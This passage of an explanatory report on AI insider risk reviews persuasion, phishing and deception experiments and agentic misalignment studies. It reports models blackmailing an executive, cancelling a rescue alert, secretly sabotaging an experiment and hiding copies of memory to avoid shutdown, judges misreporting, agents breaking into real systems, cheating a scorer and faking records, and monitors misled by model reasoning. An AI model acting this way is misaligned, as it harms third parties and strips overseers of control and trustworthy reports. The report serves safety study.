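Death certification in England and Wales took even longer to reform. Since September 2024, the law has required a medical examiner, a senior doctor who did not treat the patient, to review every death that a coroner does not investigate. This addresses the weakness that Shipman exploited, provided the examiner looks beyond the treating doctor's account. In Queensland, about 16 years after the sewage attack, state auditors were still warning that organisations commonly secure their financial systems but not always the computers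 that run their infrastructure. The Queensland Audit Office's *Security of critical water infrastructure* lists trusted insiders among the threats.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

None of the four needed exceptional intelligence to deceive people. They left things out, gave plausible excuses and benefited from other people's reluctance to suspect them. A human-level AI could do the same if it had comparable access. The cases are much weaker evidence of what would motivate an AI. The co-pilot was ill and suicidal, the man in Queensland wanted revenge, and Hanssen wanted money and excitement. An AI need not have any of these motives, and experiments that place models in an insider's position are better evidence of how they would behave.

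Fear of punishment restrains many people. Hanssen told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. This fear did not stop a co-pilot who intended to die, and the prospect of losing his career probably encouraged him to hide his illness. Nobody can imprison an AI, but its developer can retrain it or switch it off. A system that aimed to avoid this might hide the problem, as the co-pilot did.

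People also get tired and careless. Hanssen stopped spying for years at a time, and towards the end of his second period he passed on documents that clearly identified him as an FBI employee. Software does not get tired, although current agents lose track of what they are doing on long tasks. Each of these men acted without an accomplice inside his organisation, while an AI might work alongside copies that share its aims.

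The biggest difference between these people and an AI may be how they get caught. A forged will exposed Shipman, a traffic stop exposed the man in Queensland, and the cash in a dresser drawer could have exposed Hanssen a decade earlier. All of these clues came from outside their work. An AI has no personal life to produce such clues, so its owners couldn't rely on the chance discoveries that have so often made up for poor monitoring.

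Having no body or private life also makes an AI easier to control. It can't hold a door shut unless somebody has connected it to the lock, and medical confidentiality doesn't protect its internal records. Its owner can keep a log of every command it gives. But the FBI also had a system that could log Hanssen's searches, so the owner would need to assign someone to read the log before anything had gone wrong.

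## How well do AI systems deceive and outwit people?

Robert Hanssen explained away his password-cracking software by saying he needed it to connect a colour printer. Any chatbot could invent an excuse that good, but experiments are needed to find out whether people would believe it and act on it. In experiments with people, researchers have tested how well AI systems can persuade, pass for human, bluff, and keep a false story consistent over days. They gave the AI its aim each time, so the results measure ability, not whether a system would deceive anyone without being told to.

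### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, probably the toughest opponents that AI persuaders have faced, for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Paid online participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a debater or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

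The debaters moved people 8.3 points further towards the assigned position than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Nineteen professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, trailed the AI by 5.9 points. Coaching helped only a little, as 43 of the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points after spending eight hours with a tool that showed what it would have written in their place.

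The AI no longer had a measurable advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held its messages to human length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI at full speed produced 294 words in under a second. Its advantage seems to come from volume, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. An operator in an emergency has no time to read 300-word messages, so the AI would lose that advantage. It would still argue about as well as a coached champion debater, and most control rooms have not had to deal with anyone that persuasive.

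Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people would donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also vanished after about four and a half months.

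A model can be this persuasive without being superintelligent. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and giving it better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. These methods increased persuasiveness more than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual. Where they made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

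*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies, some of which found models less persuasive than people, and attributed much of the variation in results to context. The 2026 experiments are stronger evidence about current systems because they used newer models and much better human opponents, but they cover only text conversations between strangers.

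### Passing for a person

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 of these tests, each lasting up to five minutes, with 284 participants. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who used internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. Without that persona, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, which suggests that some judges made little effort.

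Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the five-minute limit, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person. But GPT-4 was already an old model. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, repeated the untimed test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail because its training data contained relatively little Finnish. The games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human and three were unsure. So extra time doesn't reliably expose a newer model, although the sample is too small to rule out that judges in general would be right twice as often as wrong.

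Posing as a particular colleague is harder than posing as an unspecified person. An AI that writes to an operator as "Anna from maintenance" could be exposed if the real Anna walks in. Spear phishing, in which an attacker sends an email tailored to its recipient, is closer to impersonating a colleague, and the email asks the recipient to do something.

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of 101 people clicked on a link in an email they were sent. Ordinary scam emails got 12% of recipients to click. Emails by human experts got 54%, as did emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. The participants had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", so they were probably more likely to click than a busy employee would be.

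In a much larger trial, AI did worse than a human expert. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university, who had received a warning and training materials a week before the emails began. About 4% clicked on generic phishing emails, 10.0% on emails tailored by AI, and 24.2% on emails tailored by a senior security researcher. The human figure is based on only 99 emails, but the difference is statistically significant. The study deliberately used modest AI models that were freely available and ran on local computers, and neither trial used a model near the 2026 frontier. Together, the two trials suggest that the AI of a year or two ago was somewhere between half as good as an expert at phishing and equally good.

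Being half as good as the human expert at phishing may be enough, because attackers can send many emails and often need only one click. If each recipient of the AI's emails has an independent 10% chance of clicking, 30 emails give a 96% chance of at least one click. The human expert would need about 11 emails for a similar chance, which would take over an hour at seven minutes each. The AI's 30 emails would cost about 90 cents.

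### Bluffing and bargaining

In bargaining, unlike in most persuasion, the other side also wants something and may be lying. The best-known result is from 2022, when Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and are free to break their promises. It scored more than twice the average of the people in its online league. Meta built Cicero specially for that game, so the result doesn't carry over to the general-purpose models that a plant would probably use.

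A quiz with money at stake comes closer to testing whether a general model can bluff. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers to two-option questions. Most participants chatted online with a partner, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human partners earned money when participants followed their advice. Participants knew the advice might not be helpful and had to judge each time whether to trust it.

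People who took the quiz alone chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time. They chose it 38% of the time when a paid human partner argued for it and 45% of the time when Claude did, so Claude raised the error rate about twice as much as the human partners. A second model, DeepSeek v3, raised errors from 25% to 42% on a somewhat different set of questions. Most people still resisted most of the attempts to mislead them.

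On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human partners, but this lead shrank by about a point with each additional question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer.

The quiz takers had nothing to offer or conceal, however, so this tested bluffing but not bargaining. A negotiator also has to keep track of what the other side knows and wants, and models were weak at this in the teammate tests and in METR's assessment of early 2026. Models have also bluffed one another in simulated nuclear crises, but that is a poor test of whether they could bluff a suspicious plant manager.

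### Keeping up a false story

A single lie may have to hold for only a minute, but the Germanwings co-pilot had to hide his illness for months. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes deception as sustained when someone's beliefs stay false over a series of interactions, in a way that benefits the deceiver. Each new message then has to be consistent with everything before it.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes the most relevant experiment, a simulation of the trust-building stage of a romance scam. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two strangers, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI posing as a freelance software engineer or a social media consultant. On the seventh day, both strangers asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers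 and the human 18%. Volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the AI than in the human.

The AI sometimes made mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name and once introducing itself a second time, but participants accepted its apology for being forgetful. A few participants wondered whether they were talking to a machine, and nearly all of those few decided that they weren't.

In a sample of 22, the difference in compliance comes to about six people. Some of that gap may reflect which app people wanted, since the AI recommended a productivity tool and the human recommended a puzzle game. The researchers also gave the AI a lot of help by writing its life story and an agenda for each day, and by building software that summarised earlier chats, added typos and delayed replies. The experiment therefore shows what people can build around a model, but is weaker evidence that a model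 could keep up a deception on its own.

An invented life story, such as that of a lonely software engineer, is also easy to keep up because the listener can't check it. A false report about an electrical transformer has to match the temperature gauge, the maintenance log and what an engineer saw when driving past that morning. An AI running a plant would therefore find it far harder to sustain a lie, unless people relied on the AI for all their information about the plant.

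### Can people tell, and what helps them?

People are poor at noticing false claims in conversation. In the policy debates, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked 70 people to rate how suspicious emails were, without telling them that the study focused on AI-written phishing. Those who saw real phishing emails found them clearly more suspicious than harmless ones, while those who saw AI-written phishing emails found them slightly less suspicious than harmless ones.

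People are fooled partly because they look for the wrong signs. The Finnish judges often took slang and missing commas as proof of a human author, and they were wrong more often than right when they relied on language. They did better when they probed the known limits of AI models. The American judges did best when they said something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, and did badly when they asked about the weather.

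There is little evidence that a general warning is enough. The quiz takers knew that their partner might mislead them, and the university staff knew that phishing emails were coming, but both groups still made many mistakes. The warnings may have prevented others, but neither experiment had an unwarned group for comparison. The click rate for generic phishing at the university was about 4%, down from 5% and 7% in the previous year's exercises, and Czybik and colleagues think improved awareness is one possible reason. The tailored emails still fooled some staff. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the team work, advises organisations to assume that such emails will compromise some accounts and to limit what an intruder could then do.

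Telling people exactly what to look for may work better. When the volunteers in the romance study learned afterwards that one of their two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which. Some of this is hindsight, but they had evidently seen enough clues to tell the two apart once they had a reason to compare them.

People also follow an AI's advice less often after catching it out once. In the quiz, when people had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, the rate at which they followed its advice afterwards fell from 73% to 61%. There was no such fall for human partners. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that someone with independent knowledge, such as an experienced operator, would soon discount an AI that lied about things they could judge for themselves. An AI that was careful to avoid this would lie only about things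 the person could not judge.

People can also use AI to check messages for deception. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check 381 emails, and it caught 97.25% of the phishing without a false alarm. Models did better when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked what its purpose was. But automatic checks that look at one message at a time can miss a slow deception. The romance-scam researchers ran three commercial filters on 250 simulated courtships in which each message was friendly and harmless by itself. The most active filter flagged 19% of the courtships, always because of an innocent remark.

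None of these experiments gave people an independent source of information that the AI could not alter, which is the most obvious defense, and the quiz even banned web searches. The results are a fair guide to how people would cope in a control room where the AI supplies all the information, but are probably too pessimistic for one with separate instruments.

### From paid volunteers to trained operators

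Participants in these studies dealt with the AI for anywhere from a few minutes to a week. An operator might work with one for months, and it is hard to say whether the extra time would help the operator or the AI. The romance study suggests that familiarity builds trust, but in the quiz, people followed the AI less as they gained experience of it. An AI that worked honestly for months could also gain the kind of trust that protected Shipman, which a week-long experiment cannot reproduce.

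The more important gap is between what these people did and what an operator would have to do. They changed an opinion, clicked on a link, installed a free app or gave away part of a £1 bonus. They hadn't been trained for years never to do these things, and no one would lose a job or die as a result. Success at one kind of persuasion doesn't guarantee success at another. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior were unrelated. The scam gangs seem to have reached a similar view. All 34 insiders who discussed AI with the romance-scam researchers in 2024 and 2025 reported using ChatGPT daily, yet the gangs left the final step, extracting the money, to their most senior people.

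How much this gap protects people depends on what the AI already controls. If it can open the breakers itself, it only needs the operator to believe a reassuring report and do nothing for a while, and the experiments on false claims suggest that people are easy to fool in that way. If a person has to take the dangerous step, the AI must persuade them to act against their training, and there is no good measurement of how often it would succeed.

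A simulator experiment could safely test whether an AI can get licensed operators to bypass an interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous action even if the controlling software orders it. The operators would work regular shifts with an AI assistant for three months. One group's assistant would be honest throughout, while a second group's would eventually try to get them to bypass the interlock. A third group would get the same request from a skilled human colleague over the same text channel, and a fourth would face the deceptive AI but also have an independent gauge. The researchers would count how many operators bypassed the interlock and time how long the rest took to report the request. With 75 operators in each group, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bypasses from 5% to 20%. A fifth group would get the deceptive AI's request on its first shift, to show how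 much difference the three months make.

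## Do AI systems act against the people they work for?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI what to make people believe. Whether an AI would act against its users without such an order depends on its motives. An AI has a motive in this sense if it keeps choosing actions that serve an aim its users would reject, whether or not it has feelings such as hatred.

### How an AI could turn against its users

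Developers train systems like the office tower's software, which can silence smoke detectors, partly by letting them try things and rewarding whatever scores well. If the score depends on how rarely tenants complain about false alarms, the software may learn to keep the detectors silent, which looks the same as keeping the building safe until there is a fire. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an old example from a boat-racing game, in which the AI kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race.

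Software that has learned the right aim can still receive an order that conflicts with it. Suppose it has learned to protect the tenants, and the owner tells it to ignore the ninth floor's detectors during building work. It could object or refuse, but it could also pretend to obey and keep monitoring them. The tenants might be grateful, but the owner would no longer know what the software was doing.

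Software may pursue a task recklessly even when it has the right aim and no conflict with the people it works for. If a building's owner wants the lifts running by nine, the software might skip the brake test because the test takes an hour. It gives the passengers' safety too little weight compared with finishing the job, though it isn't trying to harm them.

### Blackmail and the server room

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In the main scenario, the emails revealed that an executive called Kyle was about to replace the model and was having an affair, but nobody told the model to blackmail him. In some versions, other emails showed that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind about the replacement, as Salib (2025) describes in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*.

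In a second, more extreme scenario, Kyle was stuck in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. An automatic alert was about to summon the emergency services, but the model could cancel it. The researchers had told the model to promote American interests, and Kyle planned to replace it with one that had different goals.

Willison, in a blog post also called *Agentic Misalignment*, and Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, report these rates:

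| Model | Blackmailed Kyle | Cancelled the rescue alert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

Among the other models in the server-room test, Claude Sonnet 3.6 cancelled the alert in 93% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 22%, GPT-4.5 Preview in 7% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. The researchers excluded any model that cancelled the alert more than 1% of the time when the scenario gave it no reason to let Kyle die, so simple confusion about the controls can't explain the high rates.

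In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi quotes Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, as saying that either a threat of replacement or a conflict of goals was enough to cause misbehavior. With neither, no model blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked secrets, in one of 100 runs. In a corporate espionage test, the researchers assured the models that they faced no threat, but the company's plans conflicted with the goal the models had been pursuing. All 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 4% of runs, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models did so in 99% or 100%.

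*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, which repeated the test on smaller models, reports that adding an instruction not to jeopardise human safety cut the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. That is a large improvement, but a rate of 37% would still be unacceptable in a human employee given the same instruction.

Anthropic's researchers warned against reading these figures as forecasts. They had deliberately removed the ethical options, which models preferred when available, and they called the server-room setup "extremely contrived". At the time, they knew of no deployed model that had behaved this way.

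### What newer models do

Developers have since made progress on the original tests. Anthropic reports that it reduced agentic misalignment rates to zero by training on a small set of conversations in which the model advises people about ethical dilemmas. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for new failures in 14 models from six companies. An AI auditor simulated the people and surroundings in each scenario. For most comparisons, the team ran each model 20 times and used GPT-5.5 to classify what it did.

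The clearest case of a model working against its users involved Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the role of a research agent at Google DeepMind. It objected to an experiment that it believed would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. The project leader overruled it and restricted its right to post. Gemini then secretly replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, so that the run would finish normally but change nothing. It reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked directly about unreported changes.

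Gemini interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid an unauthorised action once. The other ten models never hid one, but in about a third of their runs they blocked or altered the experiment without permission and told the team. This was still disobedience, but people could correct it because the models had disclosed it.

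In a related scenario, Gemini had instructions to accept a shutdown gracefully, but it copied its memory files to a public site. When the operator ordered it to remove the copy, it deleted the visible one and secretly made another.

Lynch and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' behavior. The judges read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's order on ethical grounds, and had to say whether it had complied. The correct answer was always "no". When told that answering "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrongly answered "yes" 86% of the time. When told that answering "yes" would do so, it answered "yes" only 17% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74% to 3%.

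Stricter definitions reduced the Claude judges' errors to between 7% and 23%. Letting them decline to answer also helped, but several still sometimes chose the wrong label instead of declining. Models from other companies erred in 1% to 14% of cases under the original prompt. The researchers had picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so this doesn't show that the other models are more honest in general.

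Most of these judges were different Claude models from the one they protected, so a second checker can share the first one's aims without being an identical copy.

Another scenario tested whether agents would obey harmful requests. A founder who was closing a startup asked an agent to help hide a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, drafted a reply that left out the payment, and removed the payment from the records. GPT-5.5 refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 of its runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In another run, GPT-5.5 instead warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop acting.

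In the fourth scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant at Anthropic and found evidence that the company was overstating a safety result. Its managers told it to drop the matter, and the system blocked its attempt to email outside auditors. Claude then gave the evidence to a frightened junior employee and helped her word an innocent-looking question to researchers at other companies. Across 13 models, the model itself sent confidential information outside the company without permission in only nine of 260 runs.

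Many of the models' stated reasons in these tests were moral. That is better than malice, but a model can be wrong about the facts, and people cannot correct a decision they don't know about. If an AI in a control room secretly refuses an instruction, that can be as dangerous as a hostile command, because operators plan their next step assuming the last one was carried out.

### Break-ins during security tests

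In several accidents in 2026, AI models attacked real victims. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security exercises. Each model was told to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits.

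- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software in a public library, from which 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that the internet around it was simulated.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data and deleted an account.
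- **An internal research model** lost its target because the target machine was set to run for only 24 hours. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet and broke into strangers' systems. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the testing software prevented it. It then broke into a third party's system and read one person's private information.

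Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions in another incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. The finding about concealment does not cover that incident.

When Anthropic disclosed the first three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it thought they were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had often described the internet as simulated. It later decided it had trusted these statements too much. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear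 statement that the evidence came from real systems.

The researchers then replayed parts of the session with altered evidence. At one decision point, they strengthened the signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. An unambiguous statement that the network was real stopped it from uploading the software by the original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when given three steps earlier.

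The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is even harder to excuse. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, and their instructions allowed only one way of solving each task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs could not be beaten that way. Instead of keeping to the permitted method, the agents looked for a way to cheat.

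OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions. The independent investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had already obtained the right answers by cheating but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they got them, so the attack did not improve their scores.

In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. One agent hesitated for that reason, then continued after another agent posted "GO" on their message board. A few refused and left. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also attacked their own developer's systems, where they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

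Unlike the Claude models, OpenAI's agents did try to hide what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained faked records of the agents' actions. The fakes they found were small, obvious experiments meant to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and gives a malicious code change with a misleading description as a representative example of the worst cases. But the records were so large that the investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

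Meta also said that one of its models had hacked another company during security testing, after a testing partner made an error, as the newsletter Cybersecurity Docket reported in *Meta: AI Model Hacked into Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*.

There is some evidence that reward hacking in training helped cause the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced this cheating. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack and tested eight of its released models in it. None of them attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking attacked it in 38% of runs.

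### Real tendencies or role-play?

Sceptics have good reasons to distrust the blackmail tests. Lynch said the team went through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to blackmail anyone. The researchers pointed out that they had placed the affair and the shutdown side by side, so a model might have treated them as cues in a story. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic traces the behavior partly to fiction about AIs that resist being switched off, so the models may have been following a familiar plot.

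However, the same prompts also led to misconduct in other companies' models, which the team had not used to develop the prompts. Misconduct almost disappeared when the researchers removed the threat and the conflict, so the models were responding to a reason to act and not just to the dramatic office setting. Even an AI that is only playing a villain can kill people if it controls real systems.

Test results are harder to interpret if models can tell they are being tested. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was real. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signs of test awareness in the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Newer models may therefore behave well on the old tests partly because they recognise them.

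In the security exercises, the effect was the opposite. Anthropic built simulated versions that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and in all of those it wrote that at least part of its surroundings was fake. Models probably treat a blackmail scenario as a test of character and a hacking exercise as a game. Gemini's sabotage fits neither pattern well. Gemini secretly interfered in seven of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion of a test, and in four of the eight in which it didn't.

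A test score can be too high or too low, depending on what the model infers about the test's purpose. This matters for AI that controls critical systems, because engineers build training simulators to look like real control rooms. A model trained on thousands of simulated power stations might have good evidence that the next one is simulated too.

The 2026 break-ins answer part of the sceptics' case, because nobody had arranged for the models to harm real organisations. But they are a poor guide to everyday use, because the developers had told the models to hack something and had switched off safeguards that their public products have. OpenAI estimates that its normal ChatGPT setup can reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from ordinary training, and found no other incident as serious as its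 four, though a model without internet access could hardly have caused one.

### Recklessness and hostile intent

A reckless system harms people because it gives too little weight to the damage its task may cause, while a hostile one knowingly works against them. One way to tell them apart is by how they respond when people clearly object. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model made no further contact with the real company after the operator firmly told it that access was prohibited. Gemini, by contrast, began its sabotage after its project leader had said no.

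The four Claude break-ins look reckless. The models pursued the task they were given, and Anthropic found no sign of any further goal. The Hugging Face agents are harder to classify because many knew they were breaking the rules. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and passwords for the group. That is the closest any of these real cases came to seeking power, but the group's main purpose was to cheat on a test.

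Recklessness is easier to correct than hostility, and newer models show some improvement. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. When the task required breaking out of a restricted computing environment, Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

A reckless model can still mislead the people or software monitoring it without intending to. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it relied on the model's reasoning, which described the network as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A monitor in a power station should therefore judge an AI by what it does to the equipment, and give much less weight to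 its explanation.

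## What could an AI running a power grid do?

An AI that ran a power grid could deliberately black out a region. If it also reported the grid's condition to the operators, it could hide the danger until it was too late for them to prevent the blackout. The length of the blackout would depend mostly on things the AI might not control, such as the devices that protect the equipment and the crews who can operate it by hand.

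### How a grid keeps running

Power grids store only a little of the electricity they carry, even with the many batteries added in recent years, so power stations have to produce almost all of it at the moment people use it. The grid's frequency, which is the number of times a second the current alternates, shows whether supply matches demand. It is normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. If people draw more power than the stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and if they draw less, it rises. Large swings in frequency can damage turbine blades, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

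A simple formula shows how quickly the frequency starts to fall after a sudden loss of supply:

fall in hertz per second ≈ normal frequency × shortfall ÷ (2 × H)

The shortfall is the missing fraction of the grid's generating capacity. H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply that full capacity. Suppose H is four seconds, and a region that has lost its links to its neighbours suddenly loses a tenth of its supply. The frequency then falls by 60 × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 4), or 0.75 hertz, each second. Automatic devices typically start disconnecting customers at 59.3 hertz, which the grid would reach in less than a second. This process, called load shedding, cuts power to some neighbourhoods so that others can keep it.

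Control-room operators deal with slower problems. They get new readings from substation sensors every few seconds and can remotely adjust generators or open and close circuit breakers (large switches). Nobody can watch thousands of readings at once, so operators rely on alarms. A main concern is how much power each line carries, because an overloaded line heats up, sags and may touch a tree. When a line disconnects, its power shifts immediately to other lines, which may then overload. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that it could survive losing any one line or generator.

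Protective relays work without commands from the control room. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line and opens the breaker if the readings look like a short circuit, often within a fraction of a second. It is designed to protect the equipment, even if that cuts off customers' power.

### Ohio, Ukraine and Natanz

On 14 August 2003, shortly after 2:14 p.m., the alarm program at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stalled. The operators did not know, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. Between 3:05 and 3:42, three major lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Just before 4:06 a fourth line disconnected, and after that nobody could stop the collapse. Within about seven minutes the blackout had spread across an area with 50 million people. Some Americans waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario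 had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The blackout probably caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone.

The operators had nearly two hours to act, and correct information was available throughout. FirstEnergy's computers were still collecting valid readings and sending them to other organisations. At 2:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, rang to report that a line had briefly disconnected, but the FirstEnergy operator dismissed this, which did not match the control room's own information. Later, the pens on the control room's paper charts drew flat lines because they were repeating the last valid reading, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no sign that anyone noticed. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that servers had failed but did not tell the operators.

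Nobody in Ohio was trying to deceive the operators. An AI that wanted them to ignore AEP's call could have made up a reason, such as a faulty sensor at AEP's end.

On 23 December 2015, attackers remotely opened breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies within half an hour, cutting off about 225,000 customers, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. The US government blames Russian state hackers. The attackers also wiped computers and disabled substation equipment to slow the repairs. At one of the companies, 30 substations were offline for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training company SANS and the power industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC. Staff restored the supply by working the equipment manually, which required people on site,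 according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*. Two months later the companies were still running their networks with restrictions.

The attackers in Ukraine made little attempt to hide the blackout once it had begun. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, hid its effects much better. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant until some broke, while the operators' screens replayed a recording of normal readings. Iran removed about a thousand centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, roughly a tenth of those installed, and replaced them within months. Outside analysts think Stuxnet had probably damaged the ones that were removed.

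Stuxnet's makers needed great skill to gain control of both the centrifuges and the readings that operators saw. An AI that ran a power grid and wrote the grid's status reports would have that kind of control from the start.

### What AI does on grids in 2026

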